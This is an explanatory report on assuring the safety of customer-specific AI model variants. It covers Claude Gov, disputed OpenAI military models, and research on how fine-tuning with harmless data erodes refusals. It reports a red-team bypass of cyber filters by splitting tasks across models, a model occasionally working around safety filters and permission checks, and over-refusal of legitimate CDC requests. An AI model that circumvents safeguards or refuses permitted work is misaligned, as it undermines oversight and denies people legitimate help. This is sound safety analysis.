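# Safety assurance for AI model variants built to different rules for different customers

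## What is a customer-specific model variant, and what would it mean to assure one?

Companies that develop large AI models usually sell one version, the general-access model, to everybody and publish safety test results for it. Some also make variants, which are versions for a particular customer or class of customers, such as a bank or an armed force. The developer makes a variant from a parent model, which is often but not always the general-access model. A variant may answer requests that the general-access model declines, or run on a customer's own network where the developer cannot monitor it. Claude Gov, which the American company Anthropic makes for national-security customers, is an example of a variant.

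Safety results apply to the model that testers evaluated. A result carries over to a variant when evidence from the parent model still supports the same claim about the variant. This depends on what the developer changed and on the kind of claim.

### How a model comes to behave as it does

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to produce text. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model has wide knowledge but no consistent way of behaving, so it will continue a dangerous recipe about as readily as a harmless one.

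Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The developer trains the model on example conversations and rewards some responses over others. Safety training is the part of post-training that aims to make the model decline harmful requests and, more generally, behave honestly and remain controllable.

Fine-tuning is training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, but a customer or contractor can also fine-tune a finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI for policymakers, notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages of a model's development. The people who fine-tune a model may therefore know little about its earlier safety training.

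Developers train models toward a behavioral specification, a written set of rules and principles. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the company's specification a "formal framework for model behavior" and lists public readability among its purposes. Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), generally favors cultivating judgment over imposing strict rules, and accepts that this gives up some predictability and makes the model's conduct harder to evaluate. This makes it harder to check a model against its specification, because testing for a disposition is more difficult than testing whether the model follows a rule.

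A specification records what the developer intends. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that production models do not yet fully reflect it, and Askell and colleagues say much the same about Anthropic's model, Claude, and its constitution. They wrote the constitution for "mainline, general-access" models, and they say that some models for specialized uses "don't fully fit this constitution." So a customer with a specialized model cannot assume that the developer even intends that model to follow the public specification.

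### Four layers at which a variant can differ

The weights are the deepest layer. Because the same weights produce every response, changing them for one purpose can in principle affect any other behavior. Nobody can yet reliably tell which behaviors changed by inspecting the altered weights, so finding out requires testing.

Standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, form a layer above the weights. The developer or customer places this text ahead of every conversation, and it can greatly affect how safely a model responds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, compares the same weights with and without the system prompt of the company's consumer website. Testers sent single harmful requests in seven languages and counted the responses that did not facilitate the harm. The share was 94.67% without the prompt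 and 99.53% with it, so failures fell from about one in 19 to one in 213. Anthropic grades this test conservatively, and many of the failures were responses that discouraged drug use but included too much procedural detail. The effect was larger in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, where the share handled appropriately rose from 60% to 94%. Those figures have wide margins of error, 14 and 7 percentage points, but the ranges do not overlap. A business that buys the model through the programming interface and writes its own prompt has neither of these configurations, so its results could be close to these or outside their range.

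The next layer is filters and monitoring, separate programs that inspect requests, responses or the model's internal activity and block or log what they flag. For cybersecurity, Anthropic first screens all traffic with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations. A second language model then examines whatever the probe flags. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1 when the filters are triggered.

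Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so the large difference in what customers can do with them comes from this layer alone. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built a working attack in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in the Firefox browser's code, in a test setup that left out some of the browser's defenses. Anthropic did not report Fable 5.1's scores on such tests because the filters fired so consistently that its performance was nearly identical to the older model's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the current generation. Fable is open to all users, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos.

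The outermost layer is the terms of use, which set who may have the model and for which purposes. These terms change which responses count as failures, though not the responses themselves. Anthropic's harmful-request tests cover requests that are harmful or that clearly violate its usage policy. If a customer's contract permits some of those requests, the tests need different grading criteria for that customer, because an answer that counts as a failure for the public model might be what the customer wants.

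Developers stack these layers deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on risk management, describes this strategy as defense-in-depth, in which safeguards at several stages limit the damage when any one of them fails. A safeguard here is anything meant to prevent harmful behavior, from trained refusals to access limits. If a developer removes one layer for a customer, a test of the full stack no longer measures the protection that remains, so the developer has to test the reduced stack.

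### The branch point

A developer can copy a model's weights at any point in training and train the copy differently. The point where a variant's training diverges from that of the general-access model is its branch point. A variant that branches off right after pretraining has the knowledge from pretraining but none of the trained refusals, while one that branches off after safety training starts with all of them, although further training may weaken them.

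AI laboratories already keep such variants for their own use. One example is the helpful-only model, which answers without safety refusals. Evaluators need it because a model that refuses to discuss a pathogen scores badly on a test of pathogen knowledge, even if it knows the answers. Anthropic found that refusals affected several of its biological tests and took some scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot instead.

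The Anthropic results suggest that a helpful-only version is only approximately the same model with the refusals switched off. It still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though the company thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Expert testers also found errors of scientific judgment, such as dose figures that turned out to be guesses, and the company says these may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version than in the released one. If two branches from one laboratory can differ in ways their makers did not intend, a customer has reason to be wary when a variant is described as "based on" a well-tested model, because it may have branched off before or after safety training.

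### Five kinds of claim

The claims in a safety report rest on different kinds of evidence. Some are about capability, meaning the best performance someone can get from a model. For example, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Evidence for such a limit has to come from determined attempts to exceed it, and refusals interfere with those attempts.

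Propensity, a separate property, is what a model tends to do when left to its training. The harmless-response percentages above are propensity results. Anthropic reported another from monitoring use inside the company, where Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launched helper programs with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The refusal rate, which is the share of a stated set of requests that a model declines, is also a measure of propensity. It can be interpreted only if the set is known, because a high rate is reassuring on harmful requests but a defect on ordinary ones.

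The strength of a claim that safeguards work depends on how hard someone tried to get past them. Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. It got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, the testers did get one by splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. These results are decent evidence about how the filters, as they were at the time, perform against testers of that skill working for that long.

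*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes an inability argument, that a system cannot cause the harm, from a control argument, that it could but something restrains it, and a trustworthiness argument, that it could but can be relied on not to. These three kinds of claim need separate treatment because a developer who switches from inability to control has conceded that the system could cause the harm, and the safety argument then depends entirely on the restraint.

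Security of the weights is a fourth kind of claim. Anyone who steals the weights can retrain them or run them without the filters, the standing instructions or the contract. Anthropic lists controls against weight theft among the protections that support its judgment that catastrophic chemical and biological risk is low. Evidence for this claim concerns buildings, networks and staff, and little of it comes from testing the model. If a customer hosts a copy, the claim must also cover the customer's premises.

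Lastly, developers make claims about their process, such as which versions they tested, whom they consulted, and what had to happen before release. Anthropic, for example, says that it evaluates multiple snapshots during training and engages outside evaluators, who may test the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Such claims can be true even if the model is unsafe, but they help readers judge how far to trust the other claims. They apply only to the release they describe, so a developer that followed its full process for the parent model may not have followed it for the variant.

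### Assurance and the safety case

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence others can examine, that a stated property holds. A developer's private conviction does not qualify, however well founded, because others cannot examine the evidence for it. A general claim that a model is "safe" is also not enough, because it does not specify which property holds.

Engineers in other fields often organize the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies this tradition to advanced AI, says Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. The standard definition it cites requires the case to hold "for a given application in a given operating environment." The safety case also has to stay current from the start of development until the system goes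 out of service. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) likewise defines an AI safety case as concerning a system "deployed to a specific setting."

Under this definition, a safety case for a public chatbot does not cover a bank's document assistant, even if the two have identical weights. Their uses and settings differ, so anyone who wants to apply the chatbot's safety case to the assistant has to argue that those differences do not matter.

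Safety cases may not suit AI at all. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the traditional practice relies on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that modern AI systems have none of these. It proposes reusable templates that developers can maintain as a system's behavior changes. The templates may help with upkeep, but they cannot supply missing evidence. For customer-specific variants, a safety case is useful mainly because writing one means recording which claim depends on which test, so that when a developer changes a layer, it is clear which claims have lost their support.

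### A bank and a defense ministry

A fictional developer has one general-access model, which has been through pretraining and safety training. The developer has published a long safety report on it, with claims of all five kinds. Two customers want something different.

A bank wants an assistant that knows its products and procedures. The developer fine-tunes the finished model on the bank's internal documents, and the bank writes a system prompt for its staff. The filters, monitoring and standard commercial terms stay the same, and nobody intends to change the behavioral specification.

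A defense ministry finds that the public model refuses too many of the ministry's ordinary requests, such as questions about weapons or targeting. The developer amends the specification, retrains the finished model to refuse fewer military requests, and adjusts the filters to match. The ministry takes over the monitoring because the model runs on a closed network.

| Layer | Bank variant | Defense variant |
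|---|---|---|
| Weights | Changed by fine-tuning on the bank's documents | Changed by retraining to refuse fewer military requests |
| Standing instructions | Changed: the bank's own system prompt | Changed: instructions for military users |
| Filters and monitoring | Unchanged | Changed: filters allow military subjects, and the ministry does the monitoring |
| Terms of use | Unchanged | Changed: the contract permits some uses that the public terms forbid |

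Both variants branch off after safety training, so both start with the parent model's refusal behavior. The defense variant may well be the riskier of the two, but its developer knows that refusals have changed and has a reason to measure them. The bank's variant was meant only to add knowledge, so everyone involved could easily assume that its safety behavior hadn't changed.

Each customer asks for evidence that its model is safe, and the developer sends both of them the published safety report. That report covers tests of the parent model, which neither customer is running, so it is unclear how much of it still applies to their variants.

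## Which variants exist, and how are they known to differ?

Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for American national-security agencies, is a close real counterpart to the fictional ministry's variant. It probably has the fullest public record of any government variant, mainly because Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court and a judge had to describe how the product works. Outsiders know much less about the versions that OpenAI, Google and xAI make for the same customer.

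### Claude Gov

The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov for about three months when Anthropic announced it in June 2025. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (Anthropic, 2025) lists four differences from ordinary Claude models. Three are improvements in capability: the models better understand intelligence and defense documents, languages and dialects that matter to national security, and cybersecurity data. The fourth is a change in behavior, since the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information."

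In the announcement, Anthropic says little about safety beyond stating that the models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models." It gives no scores and does not identify the parent model or branch point. The tests could have measured the one change in refusals that Anthropic advertised only if they included requests about classified material. If they did, a model that refuses less should have scored differently on those requests, but Anthropic does not report the difference.

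In the announcement, Anthropic also does not specify whether it changed the model's weights, its system prompt or both. It is hard to improve a model's command of a dialect with a system prompt, so Anthropic probably changed the weights. The lower refusal rate could come from retraining, a new system prompt or both.

Some of these gaps closed on August 27, 2026, when Judge Rita Lin ruled in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War, the government's current name for the Department of Defense. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three protections on the commercial version of Claude: alignment training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy. Lin writes that Claude Gov also has some of these.

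Alignment training is meant to make the model follow human values and intentions more reliably. The order does not describe how Claude Gov's training differs from the commercial model's, so training remains the least documented layer, though it is the deepest.

Lin is much more specific about monitoring. The commercial model has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene or otherwise affect the model's behavior. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so in effect only the customer's side could read them.

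The usage policy is looser too. By January 2026, the version that applied to the Department's work permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But the court found that this policy is "a purely contractual limit." Anthropic cannot enforce it technically or directly see how the Department uses the model.

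An earlier ruling in the same case, *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, adds that Claude Gov can analyze documents marked "Top Secret." It gives this as an example of how Claude Gov's safeguards differ from those of the civilian models, which suggests that the civilian models tend to decline such documents.

After Anthropic delivers the model to the Department or a prime contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or read the prompts. The deployed model is static, and updating it means training a new model to replace it. This helps assurance because the tested weights stay in use. But Anthropic cannot learn from failures in the field unless the customer reports them, and it cannot tighten a filter when someone finds a way around the refusals.

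The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* gives an example of how little Anthropic can see of how its tools are used. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, he said he did not know.

Before a new Claude model goes into operational use, cloud providers and the Department also run their own evaluations, which Anthropic does not supervise. They give the model realistic prompts and compare its behavior with baselines and with human responses. The order describes the procedure but gives no results, and the public has not seen these evaluations of Claude Gov or Anthropic's own.

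This account seems reliable on how Claude Gov is set up, but it contains almost nothing on how the model behaves. Much of it rests on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had an interest in showing that it could not interfere with deployed models, because the government had justified its actions partly by fear that it could. But the government did not rebut the evidence, and its lawyers relied on the same declaration to describe the Department's testing. Anthropic also admits that it cannot enforce its own policy, which a company would be unlikely to invent to impress customers.

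Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received authorization at the highest levels of cloud security for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. These official approvals are evidence about the security of the company and its hosting, but not about what the model will refuse.

It is also unclear which rules Anthropic trained Claude Gov to follow. Anthropic says that some of its specialized models do not fully fit its January 2026 constitution, and Claude Gov is an obvious candidate. If it is one of these models, readers of the constitution cannot tell which provisions still apply to it, and so cannot tell whether a given response is a fault or intended.

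### The refused prompts at the CDC

Agencies want variants because the general commercial model can refuse legitimate requests. In 2025, it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. An agency that studies dangerous diseases has good reason to ask questions that would look alarming from a stranger.

According to the court, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to enable use "in a manner appropriate to the CDC's mission and expertise." Government lawyers repeatedly raised the incident in the lawsuit. Lin found no evidence in the record that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that the agency disliked the outcome.

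The order does not describe the fix. Anthropic could have relaxed a filter for the CDC's account, written different standing instructions or moved the agency to another model. Any of these would have given the CDC a variant, and each would have needed different retesting. Small accommodations like this one may be fairly common, and they are easy to miss because nobody announces them as products.

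### The lawsuit over the terms of use

The litigation began with a dispute over the outermost layer, the usage restrictions. In fall 2025, the Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses," a term it soon required in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

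Anthropic's reasoning was partly technical. It held that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and Amodei wrote to the Department in January 2026 that the company's proposals arose from "our understanding of how these particular models behave." The restriction on autonomous weapons was therefore partly a safety claim that there was not enough confidence in the model for that use. Deleting the clause would have removed this warning from the contract without changing the model's reliability. According to the order, Anthropic based its conclusion on training and testing, but the order does not describe the tests.

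Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, set a deadline of February 27, 2026. That day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Department would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. On March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Department had relied on two statutes.

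In California, Judge Lin provisionally blocked the measures on March 26. In August she ruled that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements and denied it due process. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* records that she vacated the designation and that the government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit was still open in October.

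On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority," according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

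One designation is void and the other remains in effect, and the future of Claude Gov at the Department is uncertain. The conflicting rulings have less bearing on the description of Claude Gov above, which rests largely on facts the government did not dispute in California.

The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect "its moral and policy judgments." Lin rejected this argument, finding no articulable basis for suspecting the company of sabotage, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. That concession applies to every supplier, so any company's customers have to rely on tests or on trust.

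### OpenAI's disputed "Mission Models"

The most explicit description of a military variant comes from a document that both parties disown. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports on contract papers that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. One of them, labeled version P00003, expands a 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million. It requires OpenAI to provide "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" and defines mission models as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates." It does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

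OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" He said the Department proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed contract leaves it out. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

There are reasons to doubt that the paper was only a draft. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final, executed contracts and told it to leave out drafts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard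 that answer. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no definite date.

The Intercept's articles, published in September 2026, reported that the correct version had still not arrived. The outlet discloses that it sued OpenAI in 2024 over the use of its articles as training data. The central evidence is a government document, so it does not depend on the outlet's credibility.

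The two sides agree on more than the argument suggests. OpenAI says the Department asked for a model that would rarely refuse. The name "Mission Model" also stayed in the deal after the disputed definition was dropped. The version that OpenAI signed on February 27 has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government has redacted all the text beneath it.

Both denials are only about a phrase, so they would still be true if a contract called for fewer refusals in other words or left the matter to engineers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used." That may be right, but the phrase could also describe a model that answers military questions freely and still declines to help with, say, a nerve agent. An outsider would need a list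 of the affected requests, or test results, to know which of these very different products the Department wanted.

### What OpenAI says it supplies

OpenAI had described the classified deployment quite differently months earlier. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (published February 28, 2026, and updated March 2) says that the company does not provide the Department with "'guardrails off' or non-safety trained models." OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (its filters and related protections), and operates and updates the classifiers itself. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved.

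The company names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It says other laboratories have reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. Lin describes Claude Gov as having a passive monitor and limits set only by contract, which broadly fits that criticism.

If the statement is accurate, the two companies have changed different layers. Anthropic handed over the filter layer and kept two prohibitions in its contract. OpenAI kept its filters but accepted wider terms: its published contract language allows "all lawful purposes" subject to certain legal and policy requirements. OpenAI's arrangement should give the developer more chance to notice and respond to misuse. However, the protection depends on how OpenAI sets its classifiers for this customer, and the company has not said how those settings compare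 with the public ones.

The February statement and the disputed clause can both be true. If OpenAI took a model with ordinary safety training and trained it further to refuse fewer military requests, the result would be neither "guardrails off" nor "non-safety trained." OpenAI also says it was unwilling "to remove key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. That rules out more, but how much more depends on which safeguards count as key.

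The released contract does not settle the matter. According to The Intercept, the February 27 amendments contain a section on "System Oversight" that might describe the safety stack, but the government redacted all of it. Evans told the outlet that the signed agreement includes the red lines.

### Other versions on government networks

Google, xAI and Anthropic signed similar agreements with the Pentagon in July 2025. All four contracts include "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, and they allow the companies to receive the Department's own benchmark datasets. This suggests that the Department expected models fitted to its work, but "refinement" could mean retraining or only better prompts. Later versions of the contracts add deliverables whose descriptions the government redacted. The documents released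 for Google and xAI contain no oversight section like OpenAI's, although The Intercept was still waiting for those on their classified deployments.

Some government versions may not differ in behavior at all. ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI launched in 2025, is a customized ChatGPT that can run in Microsoft's government cloud. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it has administrative controls that help agencies comply with public-sector cybersecurity rules. These features concern hosting and access and do not imply that the model follows different rules. An agency could still get different responses from the same model by adding its own system prompt, just as a system prompt changed Claude's test results.

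The Department added versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil in August 2026. Their presence on a military platform does not show which layers changed. They could be the commercial models under a government contract or retrained models, and a buyer should ask for different evidence in each case.

### Restricted and private commercial versions

Commercial developers also relax their rules for customers they have vetted. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. It has since added roughly 150 organizations in over fifteen countries. Government partners also received access. The court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos that spring, while Anthropic was fighting its designation as a security risk. It is unclear whether the government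 partners received the same version as the companies.

The later Mythos 5.1 is much better documented than Claude Gov, whose customers have no published results for the weights they use. Mythos 5.1 shares its weights and system card with Fable 5.1, so the vetted cybersecurity and biomedical organizations using it can look up published results for those weights.

Developers and cloud companies sell private fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies examples, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and only that customer can use the result. The fictional bank's assistant is one such variant. The provider can keep its filters because it still hosts the model. A company that downloads an open-weight model, whose weights anybody may copy, can fine-tune it on its own machines and need not keep any filters. These private versions may well outnumber all the others, and they would not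 ordinarily get a public safety report because only one company uses each.

In the table, "none known" means we know of no published evaluation of that particular variant. The developer or the customer may have private results.

| Variant | Layers changed | Evaluation published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Monitoring and terms of use; weights probably; standing instructions unknown | None known; Anthropic says it ran its usual safety tests | Anthropic; U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
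| Claude at the CDC, after the 2025 fix | Unknown | None known | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| OpenAI Mission Models | Unknown; a disputed document calls for minimal refusals | None known | The Intercept |
| OpenAI's classified deployment | Terms of use; OpenAI runs the filters, with unknown settings; weights unknown | None known | OpenAI |
| Google and xAI prototypes for the Pentagon | Unknown; contracts mention "refinement" | None known | The Intercept |
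| ChatGPT Gov | Hosting and administrative controls; any change in behavior unknown | None known | SiliconANGLE |
| ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | Unknown | Unknown | No technical description known |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Filters and terms of use; same weights as Fable 5.1 | Yes, in a joint system card | Anthropic's system card |
| Private fine-tuned versions | Weights, often standing instructions; filters vary | Not ordinarily | Varies by provider |

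## Why does fine-tuning weaken safeguards, and can they be made to last?

The fictional bank's assistant may refuse fewer harmful requests than its parent model, although nobody intended that. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that further training on ordinary, harmless examples can make a model answer harmful requests it used to decline. How much safety declines varies greatly with the model, training method and test, and in some experiments it did not decline.

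### What harmless training data does to refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering uses the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the responses. The share of responses given the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than others, so a spot check on some other subject could have missed the damage.

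The policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) recommended warning customers that fine-tuning may remove the original guardrails. It gave the example of a company that customizes a model for a school app without realizing that the training also removed safety measures.

Those two models are long obsolete, but *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger losses in two newer ones, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both are small open-weight models, with roughly 8 and 7 billion weights. The paper measured attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful response. Papers use this term even when the tester makes the requests without any tricks.

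The researchers compared two ways of training on Alpaca. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, typically less than 1% of the model's size. The last column of the table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

| Model and method | Attack success before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | Knowledge score: before, after 100, after 5,000 |
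|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6%, 55.0%, 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6%, 68.2%, 65.3% |
| Qwen, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3%, 69.7%, 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3%, 74.2%, 71.7% |

Full fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples was enough to ruin Llama's refusals. It also lowered the model's general knowledge score by almost 14 points, and 5,000 examples brought the score close to the 25% expected from guessing. A customer would probably notice damage on that scale and start again. The LoRA result for Llama at 5,000 examples is more worrying in practice. That model complied with nearly half of the harmful requests but lost only about three points on general knowledge, so nothing in ordinary use would reveal the problem.

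Extra safety training before fine-tuning did not prevent the collapse in refusals. Guo and colleagues first trained copies of Llama on additional refusals until the attack success rate was 0%. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the rate rose to 85.7% in the copy trained on 256 extra safety examples and to 59.6% in the copy trained on about 10,000. A parent model's perfect score is therefore a poor guide to how well its refusals will survive fine-tuning.

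Safety losses look smaller in the published fine-tuned models that Han and Takahashi (2026) audited in *Safety Direction Adapter*. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 4.9 points worse on safety than that model, while a smaller group based on Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss. The Llama average includes the raw pretrained model, which scored 17.5 points worse; without it, the loss would be about 3 points. One derivative scored 6 points better than its parent. The sample favors well-documented models and includes some that their makers deliberately made less safe, so it does not show how often fine-tuning weakens safety by accident.

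Training a variant like the fictional defense ministry's to refuse fewer legitimate military questions carries an additional risk. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that similar training, in which a model learns to answer harmless requests it used to refuse, can also make it answer harmful ones. Whether such training also changes behavior other than refusal is a separate problem.

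### Why refusals are fragile

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one may be at work in the same model.

One explanation is that safety training mostly shapes the first few words of an answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. An answer that begins "I cannot" will nearly always continue as a refusal, so safety training can succeed by making such openings likely, which leaves little pressure to change the rest of the answer.

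In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern by comparing safety-trained models with their pretrained versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The two differed far more in the first few tokens than in later ones. The researchers also tested a pretrained Llama-2 model with no safety training, which gave harmful responses to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot," the share fell to 2.1%. Because the pretrained model could already refuse once it had the opening, safety training may have added little more than the opening.

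If that is right, fine-tuning can undo the protection by disturbing only a few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the earliest tokens most, but that test used harmful training examples. Guo and colleagues provide the evidence for harmless data. They forced their damaged Llama models to open each answer with an apology. In the copy with about 10,000 extra safety examples, attack success dropped from 59.6% to 2.1%. In the copy with 256, it was still 34.9%, down from 85.7%. The opening words seem to account for much of the lost protection, though clearly not all of it in the second model.

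A related explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of the model, which could easily be disrupted when training adjusts the weights for another purpose. A model represents a request as long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. Han and Takahashi review research that traces refusal to one direction, or a few, in the space of these activations. Researchers have removed much of a model's refusal behavior by suppressing such a direction.

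Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. The most sensitive direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. After training on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in one component of the last layer grew 11.2 times for refusals and 1.2 times for science questions. The researchers also examined the model's signals for refusing and complying at each layer. The signal for refusing still grew, but the signal for complying had overtaken it.

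They then copied the last layer's activations from the undamaged model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of refusal's lead over compliance at the first word. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last layer's activations almost determine the next word in any model, so copying them would transfer most of the behavior whatever had caused the change. The sensitivity measurements are more informative. *RefusalGuard* (2026) offers some independent support. It reports that LoRA training on school mathematics substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and that a method designed to preserve the internal structure behind refusals kept much more of it.

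The third possible cause is forgetting. Neural networks tend to lose skills that new training does not use, and a set of banking documents contains no examples of refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues tested this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in two public datasets, then trained it on its own answers. The questions and training procedure were the same as in training on human-written answers, but the model's own answers contained almost nothing new to it, and harmfulness ended up much lower. The damage therefore seems to come from new content or a new style rather than from the fine-tuning process itself.

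However, fine-tuning does not seem to erase the model's ability to recognize harm. Guo and colleagues brought attack success back to 0% with 10 safety examples after the 100-example runs, and with 50 after the 5,000-example runs. Ten examples could hardly teach a model to recognize eleven categories of harm, so it must have kept most of that ability but no longer acted on it. Loss of the ability itself is more plausible in the long runs, where general knowledge also declined.

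Some earlier researchers attributed the damage to particular training examples that change the weights in ways that conflict with safety. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety by one measure, attacks still succeeded 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Selecting the bank's documents carefully might reduce the damage, but the resulting model would still need testing.

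### Unstable safety scores

Suppose the bank's supplier does test the assistant, and it scores a few points worse than the parent model. That difference may mean nothing.

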